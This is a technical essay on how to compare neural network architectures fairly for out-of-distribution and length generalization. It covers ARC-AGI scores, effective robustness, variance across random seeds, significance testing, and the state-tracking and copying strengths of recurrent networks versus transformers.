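A plain design has since overtaken HRM and TRM on the public tasks. In September 2026, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* described a transformer with 75 million parameters that trained from scratch and answered the tasks in a little over four hours on a single GPU. Its positional encoding gives each cell's row, column, and grid. Training the model to predict four tokens at a time instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%. The model also produces candidate answers from several rotated and recolored versions of a puzzle and ranks those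 answers.

Pathway, an AI lab, built BDH-CQ, a recurrent model with 150 million parameters. Pathway (2026) reports 29.5% on the public tasks and emphasizes the computed cost of $0.0007 per task. According to *BDH-CQ* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Mixpeek, the model reads the demonstrations into its recurrent memory when it answers.

| Model | Design | Parameters | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Use of the evaluation tasks' demonstrations |
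|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Two recurrent modules | 27 million | 41% | Trains on them |
| TRM | One recurrent network | 7 million | 45% | Trains on them |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | One recurrent block | 13.6 million | 59.5% | Trains on them |
| Cognizant's model | Transformer | 75 million | 76% | Trains on them and reads one when answering |
| BDH-CQ | Recurrent | 150 million | 29.5% | Reads them when answering |

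Training on the demonstrations is now common practice, and *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) adds synthetic tasks to them. The last row therefore isn't comparable with the others, because a model that adjusts its weights to each evaluation task has an easier problem than one that only reads the examples. We can conclude little about recurrence from BDH-CQ's lower score. A fair comparison would also require knowing what BDH-CQ trained on beforehand. Pathway says in *Introducing BDH-CQ* that an independent evaluation of the deployed system reproduced its result, but an evaluator who can only send questions to a model can confirm its score and not its training data.

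All the scores in the table are on public tasks. ARC Prize verifies results on its hidden sets and treats public-set scores as self-reported on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. HRM's score fell nine points on hidden tasks, and Cognizant's model would still score far higher than HRM after a similar drop. Cognizant reports about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

Cognizant's result makes it hard to argue that small models need a hierarchy, or even recurrence, to do well on ARC-AGI-1. A self-reported result from the blogger mvakde is consistent with this. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that matched TRM after 90 minutes of training on one consumer GPU. An earlier version of the post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, attributes most of the improvement over a previous attempt to more varied data, eight layers instead of four, and newer layer components.

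Large models have improved much more. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) notes that HRM's 2025 score was remarkable partly because it beat many commercial language models. By June 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) had reported a system built on large commercial models that solved 94.5% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 72.9% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where HRM had scored 32% and 2%. These models were trained on far more data, little of it public, so their scores are not evidence about architecture. But researchers can no longer support a claim about a small model's design by showing that it outscores large models on ARC.

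Swapping the training and inference setups of TRM and Cognizant's transformer would be more informative than adding another entry to the table. TRM would get the grid coordinates, the demonstration in its input, the extra prediction targets and the ranking of candidates. The transformer would get TRM's augmentation, task embeddings and voting. It could also get TRM's repeated supervised passes, but only as a separate condition, because they would make it recurrent.

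## Scores, random seeds and uncertainty

Even with every control described so far, the ranking of two architectures can reverse depending on how the experimenter scores them and how many training runs the scores come from.

### Measures of robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two hypothetical models. One scores 80% in distribution and 75% out of distribution, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses only 5, so they call the first more robust. They then propose a measure that allows for the fact that models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Effective robustness is OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts:

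$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with ID accuracy $x$ tend to reach. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues converted the ID and OOD accuracies of 78 standard image classifiers from $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ and fitted a straight line. If the same procedure on standard transformers gave $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = \frac12 \ln\frac{x}{1-x} - \ln 2$, three invented models would score as follows.

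| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop (points) | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | **76%** | 22 | 77.8% | −1.8 |
| B | 50% | 40% | **10** | 33.3% | +6.7 |
| C | 90% | 72% | 18 | 60.0% | **+12.0** |

Each measure has a different winner. A has the highest OOD accuracy, which supports the claim that it will get the most answers right on shifted data. This matters most to someone choosing a model to use. B has the smallest drop, which only supports the claim that its ID score is the closest guide to its OOD score. A small drop is weak evidence of quality, since a model that guesses on both test sets has no drop. C has the highest effective robustness, which supports the claim that it handles the shift better than a standard transformer with the same ID accuracy would. This is close to what designers of a new architecture usually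 mean to claim.

A useful change should raise both $\rho$ and OOD accuracy itself, because $\rho$ can be high even when OOD accuracy falls. On a test of small changes between video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But a group of these models averaged 8.5 points lower on the shifted test than the ordinary models they came from.

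Measuring effective robustness also requires a reliable baseline line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found a very precise linear relationship for many image shifts. Changing the architecture, model size or training time moved models along the line but rarely off it. But on tissue images from an unseen hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative.

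Effective robustness doesn't help compare models on synthetic sequence tasks, where most candidates score 100% in distribution (ID). Those candidates all get the same predicted OOD accuracy, so effective robustness ranks them exactly as OOD accuracy does. For parity or SCAN, reporting OOD accuracy beside ID accuracy is enough. Effective robustness is more useful for natural shifts, where ID scores differ, as in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022). But models pretrained on different data have no single ID test set in common, a problem that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses.

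A good score on one shift may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. At each checkpoint they measured how far OOD accuracy lay above or below what ID accuracy predicted, and they correlated these residuals between datasets. The residuals for the same pair of datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. These correlations are between checkpoints of the same model, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings of architectures, but they are a good reason to report each shift separately.

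### Per-token accuracy and exact match

Exact match counts an output as correct only if every token is correct, while per-token accuracy scores each token separately. If errors are independent and each token is correct with probability $p$, the expected exact match over $n$ tokens is $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, exact match is 67% for 20 tokens and 13% for 100. Exact match can therefore fall steeply with length even when per-token accuracy stays the same.

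Errors within a sequence are often correlated. Suppose a model reports the running parity of 100-bit strings, and in half of them it misses one flip at a random position. Every answer from that point on is wrong. Per-token accuracy is about 75% and exact match is 50%. If the errors were independent, the same per-token accuracy would give an exact match of practically zero.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained standard transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100. Their best models used FIRE, a learned relative positional encoding, with randomized positions. Apart from two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit. Exact match gives such an answer the same score as one with every digit wrong, although about 99% of its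 digits are right.

Exact match is the better main score for a claim that a model has learned a rule, because a model that applies the rule correctly gets every token right. Per-token accuracy helps to diagnose failures, but a trivial strategy can score well on it, as with the model that always predicts another b. Papers should also state whether the model receives its own earlier outputs or the correct ones when it predicts each token, because a mistake can spread through the context only if the model receives its own outputs.

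### Accuracy at each length

Averaging over a wide range of lengths can hide where a model fails. Suppose two models train on parity strings of up to 40 bits. Model X scores 100% up to length 150 and performs at chance on longer strings, while model Y scores 62% at every length.

| Test lengths | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 41–200 | 84% | 62% |
| 41–500 | 62% | 62% |
| 41–1,000 | 56% | 62% |

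Which model wins depends on the maximum length the experimenter chooses. A plot of accuracy against length would show that X has learned something that works at almost four times the training length, while Y does only slightly better than guessing. In Zhou and colleagues' plots, for example, the best FIRE run stays near 100% up to 100 digits, while the best runs with other encodings decline visibly beyond 60. The same applies to nesting depth.

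If a table needs a single number, a reasonable one is the greatest tested length up to which accuracy stays above a fixed threshold, such as 90%. The designers should choose the threshold before testing and set it well above the score for guessing.

### Why equal ID scores hide different solutions

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training data. BERT is a pretrained transformer with learned absolute positional encoding. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in distribution. The OOD test included pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

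In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute such results to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with equally good ID performance. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which one it returns. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the training data favor the wrong rule and all runs fail in the same way.

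If runs with different seeds all follow the same wrong rule, the architecture and training procedure together probably bias the model toward that rule, whereas a split between rules means the bias is weak. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing this variation may require stronger inductive biases, so the spread between seeds is also a result that a new architecture could improve.

There is some evidence that the runs find different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the BERT runs that generalize and those that rely on word overlap in separate basins, or low-loss regions of weight settings.

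Results also vary between models trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues trained ten transformers on identical data in the same order. All ten had perfect accuracy in distribution, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. They then tested every combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders and found that both mattered, although some initial weights generalized well under every order. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), which also studies addition, reports that accuracy on longer inputs fluctuated during training, so the step at which training stops adds some randomness to the score.

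Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of seeds, enough to see the shape of the distribution of scores. They trained transformers with rotary encoding to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match, which could create such clusters by turning small differences into all-or-nothing scores, with the largest loss on any token in each output, averaged over the test set.

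Part of any variation in scores between runs comes from the finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates this part by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 on unlimited test data. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited data, so most of its variation would remain however large the test set. With 1,000 OOD items, the sampling of items gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points, far too little to explain a range of 66 points.

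### Best run, mean and success rate

Suppose ten runs of a standard transformer all score 60% out of distribution, while three runs of a rival model score 100% and seven score 10%. The rival's best run is better than the transformer's (100% against 60%), but its mean is worse (37% against 60%). If a run counts as a success when it scores at least 95%, the rival succeeds in three runs out of ten and the transformer in none.

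Delétang and colleagues report the best run, which shows that training can find the solution. But the best score tends to rise with the number of runs, so both architectures need the same number. The mean is the expected score of one new run, although here no run of the rival architecture scores near 37%. The success rate measures how reliably training finds the solution, and it is usually the most relevant number for a claim about inductive bias.

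Zhao and colleagues report the success rate and the mean of the successful runs separately. On a counting task, overall mean accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because larger models succeeded less often, while the mean of the successful runs did not fall. They count a run as successful above 20% accuracy, which suits a study of when an ability first appears, but a claim that a model has learned the exact rule needs a threshold near 100%. A plot with one dot per run lets readers apply their own threshold.

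### Testing a difference between architectures

Suppose a rival succeeds in 6 runs out of 10 and a standard transformer in 3 out of 10. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least this large would occur if architecture made no difference. There are 9 successes among 20 runs, and under that assumption every way of distributing them is equally likely. The probability that the rival gets 6 or more is

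$$\sum_{k=6}^{9} \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}} \approx 0.185$$

If a rival succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and the transformer in 3 of 10, the two-sided p-value, which counts equally large gaps in either direction, is about 0.37. The result is compatible with no difference between the models, even though the rival succeeded twice as often. The rival would have needed 9 successes against the transformer's 3 to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the success rates stayed at 60% and 30%, the p-value would be about 0.11 with 20 runs of each model and about 0.04 with 30. Many OOD comparisons use five seeds or fewer, so they can detect only very large differences in reliability.

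The training run has to be the unit of analysis. Suppose 6 of 10 runs score 100% and 4 score 0%, each on 1,000 items. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives a mean of 60% with a standard error of 0.5 points, while treating the ten runs as the sample gives a standard error of 16 points. The smaller figure reflects only the uncertainty in measuring these ten models, but a claim about an architecture also covers future runs. For the share of runs that succeed, an exact binomial interval works even with few runs. With 6 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%.

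Pairing runs by seed can remove some of the noise. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) trains every architecture with the same four seeds, which control the initial weights and the data order. The experimenter can then analyze the differences between architectures within each seed. Sharing the data order is useful because some orders may help both models. Sharing the seed for the weights does little, since the same random numbers fill matrices with different shapes and roles. A better design uses one seed for the data order, shared by both models, and another for the weights.

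A few runs are not enough, even when they are paired by seed. If one model beats another at all four seeds, a sign test, which counts only which model scored higher in each pair, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds, with the same model ahead at all six. A test that also uses the size of each difference can get there with fewer seeds, but it relies on assumptions about the distribution of the differences that may not hold when scores fall into two clusters.

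A benchmark with several tasks also needs a correction for the number of tests, $m$. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With five tasks and p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.01. Under Holm's method the second is also significant, because 0.011 is below 0.0125, and the procedure stops at the third, because 0.020 is above 0.0167. Researchers should choose one main score per task in advance, since testing every length separately would add dozens of tests.

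### Reporting only the runs that fitted the training data

Some papers leave out runs that never learned the training task. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does this for an important baseline. The paper's own model is a tiny recurrent-depth transformer whose positional encoding finds the most deeply nested part of an expression, so that each iteration can evaluate it. Trained on expressions of depth 1 and 2, the model converged in 10 of 10 runs on arithmetic modulo 10, and in 9 of 10 runs each on Boolean logic and ListOps. The trained models were perfect at every depth from 3 to 30.

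The baseline was an ordinary looped transformer, run with five seeds for each of three positional encodings. Ito and colleagues report accuracy only for seeds that reached at least 95% on both training depths.

| Task (score for guessing) | Encoding | Seeds that fitted | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (10%) | Learned | 1 of 5 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| | Rotary | 1 of 5 | 73% | 18% | 0% |
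| | FIRE | 1 of 5 | 100% | 23% | 3% |
| Boolean (50%) | Learned | 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| | Rotary | 5 of 5 | 98% | 50% | 12% |
| | FIRE | 3 of 5 | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| ListOps (10%) | Learned | 1 of 5 | 98% | 37% | 7% |
| | Rotary | 1 of 5 | 100% | 43% | 8% |
| | FIRE | 1 of 5 | 97% | 38% | 12% |

Each arithmetic and ListOps row comes from a single run. Even if we pool the three encodings, zero successes in three fitted runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 71% among fitted runs. The Boolean rows are much better evidence because none of the 13 fitted runs generalized, which puts the upper limit at about 25%.

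Some of the scores are also odd. The rotary arithmetic run scores 73% at depth 2, although it had to reach 95% to be included. Ito and colleagues balanced the answers in the training set, and the test expressions may have had a different mix. On Boolean logic at depth 10, the rotary models score 12%, far below chance. They must be giving systematically wrong answers or answers that aren't truth values, which doesn't fit the paper's general description of a collapse toward chance.

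Counting all runs compares the reliability of the complete systems, including their training setups. On arithmetic, Ito and colleagues' model succeeded in 10 of 10 runs and the baseline with any one encoding in 0 of 5 (Fisher p-value of about 0.0003), so their system is clearly more reliable. But four of the five baseline runs failed on the training depths, so they are no evidence about which rule the looped transformer prefers. Ito and colleagues say that these runs had not fully converged, and they don't claim that the baseline is unable to fit. They chose their model's hidden size by checking when it would converge, then gave the baseline matched settings and the same number of epochs. Separate tuning and longer training might well have produced more fitted baseline runs.

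Leaving out unfitted runs is legitimate when the claim is conditional: among models that have learned the training task, which ones generalize? Veitsman and colleagues' rule of counting only runs with zero training loss suited their question for this reason. It is not legitimate for a claim about how reliably an architecture generalizes, because

$$P(\text{generalizes}) = P(\text{fits}) \times P(\text{generalizes} \mid \text{fits})$$

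In the example with 6 and 3 successes, suppose all ten of the rival's runs fitted the training data but only four of the transformer's did. The rival leads by 60% to 30% over all runs, but counting only the runs that fitted puts the transformer ahead by 75% to 60%. Those runs may also be unrepresentative, because the seeds that let a transformer fit a hard task might be the ones that lead it to the general rule.

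An experimenter who conditions on fitting should set the threshold in advance, apply it to ID accuracy only, and use the same one for both architectures. The paper should report how many runs of each architecture were trained, how many fitted, and the OOD results for both all runs and the fitted ones. If one architecture fits much less often, it is better to tune it further or train it longer until most of its runs fit.

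## Where architectural advantages have held

Some gaps between architectures have appeared in several independent studies and are too large for tuning or random seeds to explain. Recurrent networks tend to do better at state tracking, transformers tend to do better at copying and retrieval, and networks with a stack or tape do better at some tasks that need one. These results still depend on details of the models and the test.

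### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of memory

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, about 6,300 of them for the main comparison of five architectures. Four tasks need only a finite number of states, four need a stack, and seven need a more flexible memory, such as a tape. They trained the models on newly sampled strings of 1 to 40 tokens, in batches of 128 for a million steps, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 tokens. Each model reads the input, then one blank token for each output token, and fills in the blanks.

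The score is the share of correct output tokens, averaged over all test lengths, for the best of ten seeds. A model solves a task if it scores at least 90%.

| Task | Guessing | Simple RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Position on a ring of five after a series of moves | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 |
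| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | 20 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 59.2 |
| Output a string twice | 50 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Sort a string of five kinds of symbol | 20 | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

Some of the trained networks work the way their designers intended. On string reversal, the Stack-RNN pushes every symbol until the first blank arrives, then pops them one by one. On parity, it pushes nothing and relies on its hidden state, as a simple RNN does.

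The transformer scores 61.9% on the ring task because its first layer averages over the whole string, so it measures how frequent each kind of move is, not how many there were. One extra move changes a frequency by 0.05 in a string of 20 tokens but by only 0.002 in a string of 500. As strings get longer, the network's representations of the five possible answers therefore get closer together, until the later layers can't separate them.

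### Why the failures are more convincing than the successes

The number of runs per task in this study was uneven, with 30 each for the simple RNN, Stack-RNN and LSTM, 150 for the transformer and 180 for the Tape-RNN. The transformer's runs covered five positional encodings (none, sinusoidal, rotary, ALiBi and a relative one). Delétang and colleagues then chose the best settings by their score on the longer strings, which amounts to selecting on the test set.

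Both choices push scores up, which makes the transformer's failures more credible and high scores harder to trust. The transformer had five times as many runs as the LSTM, selected by test score, and still reached only 52% on parity. Its 91.9% on sorting is the best of ten seeds whose mean was 35.7%, while the LSTM's mean was 79.4%. The Tape-RNN's mean was 90.0% on outputting a string twice but only 66.1% on finding a missing symbol in a duplicated string, where its best run scored 100%.

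Differences in model size probably don't explain the gaps, although the study describes no attempt to match sizes. The LSTM has 256 units and a very small input alphabet, so it has about $4 \times 256^2$, or 0.26 million, weights. The transformer has five blocks of width 64, which gives it about 0.25 million weights if its feed-forward layers have the usual width. The simple RNN has only a quarter as many weights as the LSTM and still solves parity.

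The Tape-RNN had help that the other models lacked. Two of its five actions jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, and some of its runs had extra blank steps for computation. To output a string twice, the network has to return to the start of the string, and one jump does this at any length. Its success shows that a network can learn by gradient descent to use a suitable set of tape operations, but it is weaker evidence that models with a tape generalize this way in general.

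Similar models with a stack also had widely different scores. Replacing the Stack-RNN's simple controller with an LSTM lowered the best score on bracketed arithmetic from 96.1% to 61.0%. A network with a nondeterministic stack, which tracks many possible stack contents at once, scored 62.4% on string reversal, a standard use of a stack.

Delétang and colleagues also argue that scale can't overcome the transformer's limits. They trained transformers with relative encoding and 5 to 25 layers for up to ten million steps, and none scored above 52.0% on parity. But the deeper models also failed at the easy task of deciding whether a string's first and last symbols are equal. The five-layer model reached 97.5% on this task, while the 20- and 25-layer models stayed at 50.1% however long they trained. A deeper transformer can represent anything the five-layer one does, so the deeper models' failure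 is most likely due to poor training at that depth, which may also explain the parity result at 20 layers.

### FLaRe's more even comparison

In a better-controlled comparison, Butoi and colleagues tested a simple RNN, an LSTM and a causal transformer on FLaRe's 18 languages. Every model had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. By the usual counting rules, that allows a width of roughly 80 for the simple RNN, 40 for the LSTM and 32 for the transformer, which leaves each of the transformer's eight attention heads only four dimensions. The transformer also used only a sinusoidal encoding, so it is a weak baseline on longer strings.

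For each language, all models were trained on the same 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Each architecture was trained ten times with each of four loss functions, and the learning rate and batch size for every run were sampled at random from the same ranges.

The benchmark has separate tests for "inductive bias" and "expressivity." In the inductive bias test, the validation strings are no longer than the training strings, and the score is the mean of ten runs. In the expressivity test, the validation strings have up to 80 symbols, and the score is the best of all 40 runs.

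| Language | Bias: transformer | Bias: RNN | Bias: LSTM | Expressivity: transformer | Expressivity: RNN | Expressivity: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 01 repeated any number of times | 72 | 97 | 97 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | 69 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| First and last symbols equal | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
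| More 1s than 0s | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| A string, a marker, the same string | 63 | 76 | 69 | 86 | 95 | 95 |

The transformer had the highest mean on only three languages: the two in the fourth and fifth rows, and strings that start with 1. In two of these, the answer depends on one or two symbols, whereas in parity changing any symbol changes the answer. Earlier theoretical work had linked this property, called sensitivity, to the transformer's difficulties.

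The mean score covers runs with randomly drawn learning rates, so an architecture can score low because it is hard to tune, not only because it tends to learn the wrong rule. Butoi and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose the loss function for each mean. The "expressivity" score reflects what training found in 40 attempts. The transformer's 60% on parity therefore doesn't show that no weights would work, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length.

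A model could get some of the high scores without learning the language. In the last row, a positive example might be 011#011. A model could check only that the string has a single marker exactly in the middle and never compare the two halves. It would accept every positive example and reject almost every random string, and these two groups make up about three quarters of the test. The rest are positive examples with a few random edits. A single edit keeps the marker in the middle only if it replaces one bit with the other, which happens about one time in six. Averaged over all numbers of edits, the check wrongly accepts roughly 15% of the edited strings, so it would score about 96% on the whole test. The best RNN and LSTM scored 95%.

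Butoi and colleagues found direct evidence of this on binary addition, where the recurrent networks reached 92% accuracy. The networks misclassified only strings with the right format but a wrong sum.

The two studies agree on parity, which is the best-supported result in either. They disagree on the task of deciding whether a string's first and last symbols are equal. Delétang and colleagues found that recurrent networks were perfect in every run and the transformer averaged 67.7%, while FLaRe found that the transformer did better. The amount of data may partly explain the difference, because the earlier networks were trained on 128 million strings and FLaRe's were trained repeatedly on 10,000. A recurrent network must learn to carry the first symbol to the end of the string, and with only a yes-or-no label, the training signal has to pass back through the whole string. Adding a loss for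 predicting which symbols can come next was crucial for FLaRe's simple RNN on this task.

### One update rule or a shortcut

A recurrent network can solve a state-tracking task of any length by reusing one update rule, but a transformer with few layers has to reach the final state in fewer steps than there are tokens. Liu and colleagues call a solution that does this a shortcut and prove that one always exists.

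One kind of shortcut treats each token as a function from the old state to the new one and combines neighboring functions in pairs. In parity, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". The string 1011 becomes flip, keep, flip, flip. Combining neighboring pairs gives flip and keep, and combining those two gives flip. Each round halves the number of functions, so 100 tokens need seven rounds, and 1,000 need ten.

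Many tasks have an even shallower shortcut, whose depth doesn't grow with length. For parity, the shortcut is to count the 1s and look up the result. But not every task has one. Suppose each token reorders five objects, and the model must report the final order. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth, with reasonable width and precision, can do this at every length unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same. Unlike parity, this task shows a limit on what transformers can represent.

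In practice, shortcuts work well in-distribution. On all 19 state-tracking tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, including the reordering task, the best transformer exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of length 100. But transformers failed on parity when the frequency of 1s or the length changed. And when training revealed the correct state at only a few positions, the LSTM stayed accurate on the reordering task, while the transformer often failed to learn a good solution.

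A scratchpad removes the transformer's weakness under distribution shift. The transformer outputs the state after each token and receives it back as input, and a bias in its attention favors recent tokens. It then only has to combine the last state with the next token, as a recurrent model does. Transformers trained this way kept perfect accuracy on parity when the frequency of 1s changed and when strings got longer. However, the model must run once per token, so it loses the speed that made a shallow transformer attractive. A scratchpad also supplies every intermediate state in training, so a fair comparison gives the recurrent model the same supervision. The advantage of recurrence on parity therefore applies to models that must answer without writing out their steps.

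### Data efficiency and visual state machines

Recurrent networks also have an advantage in data efficiency, even when training covers every length that will occur in use. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained and tested both architectures on the same lengths, and the number of examples needed grew much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks, both with the length of the string and with the number of possible states. This is probably partly because transformers share little of what they learn between lengths, as the results on addition modulo 5 suggested. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues note that recurrent networks are slower to train.

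Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, tested state tracking in images. In one task, the model must decide whether the number of pressed switches in a randomly scattered set is odd or even. In another, arrows link the switches in order. An unpressed switch adds 1 to a running total modulo 3, and a pressed one reverses the direction, so that later unpressed switches subtract 1 until the next reversal. Training images had 2 to 10 switches, and OOD images had up to 20.

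The recurrent model is an LSTM that takes in a small, sharp patch of the image and a larger, blurred patch around it, then selects the next location. It kept its accuracy on images with more switches than in training. A fine-tuned vision-language transformer with 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, rotary encoding) did well in distribution, but its accuracy fell sharply out of distribution, even though it had learned to write out the positions of the switches.

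These two systems differ in pretraining, size, image processing and output format, so the gap between them can't be attributed to recurrence. A comparison within the LSTM system is more informative. When Madan and colleagues gave the same recurrent core a view of the whole image, its OOD accuracy fell too. Recurrence was not enough, apparently because the network could still learn a shortcut from the whole image. A text model reads its tokens one at a time, so experiments on strings provide a local view by default.

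### Why "recurrent" is too coarse a label

State-space models are recurrent too, yet most of them fail at state tracking on longer sequences. The best known of the papers that Madan and colleagues cite on this is *The Illusion of State* (2024) by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, who show that common state-space models share the transformer's theoretical limit. The reason lies in the form of the update. In most of these models, each number in the state changes independently:

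$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current token but not on the state. This form restricts what the models can do, because two updates with factors $a_1$ and $a_2$ multiply the earlier state by $a_1 a_2$ in either order. But swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

Parity doesn't depend on order, so a single number could track it. With $a_t = -1$ for a 1, $a_t = 1$ for a 0 and $b_t = 0$, the state's sign would record the answer at any length. But in Mamba, $a_t$ is the exponential of a negative number, so it lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by it can shrink the old state but never change its sign, which rules out this solution.

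Newer designs let the numbers in the state mix. Bouhadjar and colleagues describe DeltaNet, which multiplies the state by the matrix

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^{\top}$$

where the vector $k_t$ and the gate $\beta_t$ depend on the token. If $k_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t = 2$, this matrix is a reflection. With $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ it becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

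which swaps two numbers exactly. DeltaProduct multiplies several such matrices for each token. Any reordering of five objects takes at most four swaps, so four factors are enough for the task that no fixed-depth transformer is believed to solve at all lengths.

The range of the gate matters as much as the form of the matrix. If $\beta_t$ comes from a sigmoid, as in the formulas from Bouhadjar and colleagues, it stays between 0 and 1. Each factor then has determinant $1 - \beta_t$, which is positive, so any product of factors also has a positive determinant. A swap has determinant −1, so the model can't perform even one exact swap, however many factors it uses. Doubling the gate's range removes this obstacle. Two models with the same name but different gate ranges can therefore differ on state tracking as an LSTM and a transformer do.

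This ability makes the models slower. DeltaNet's parallel code runs around 10% slower than the code for a comparable model without mixing, and DeltaProduct with four factors loses about half its throughput.

Bouhadjar and colleagues compared these designs on sequences from artificial grammars, with distracting symbols inserted between the relevant ones. Mixing did not affect whether models could ignore the distractors, but it was critical for generalizing to sequences longer than those in training. The designs also differ in how many parameters control the update. In the largest configurations, DeltaProduct uses 6.7 million, while GLA, which has no mixing, uses about 21,000. A fairer comparison is between Mamba, which uses 1 million and has no mixing, and Gated DeltaNet, which uses 1.7 million and has mixing.

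### Copying and retrieval

Transformers do better than recurrent models when a task requires exact access to many earlier tokens. Butoi and colleagues cite two examples. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) showed, by proof and experiment, that transformers copy strings better than modern recurrent models, whose fixed-size state limits how much they can store. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers also outperform both older and newer recurrent models at deciding whether two strings are equal.

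FLaRe's recurrent networks beat the transformer at recognizing a string followed by its copy, which seems to contradict this. But a model can score 96% on this test without comparing the two halves, so the test measures little about copying ability.

The main table of Delétang and colleagues also seems to contradict it, with the transformer scoring 52.8% on outputting a string twice. However, in those runs the transformer had to produce the whole output at once. An appendix repeats the experiment with models that produce one token at a time and read their own output.

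| Task, one token at a time | Simple RNN | Stack-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output a string twice | 50.3 | 50.7 | 100 | 51.7 |
| Add two binary numbers | 49.8 | 51.7 | 69.0 | 53.9 |
| Sort a string | 28.9 | 52.8 | 40.4 | 92.9 |

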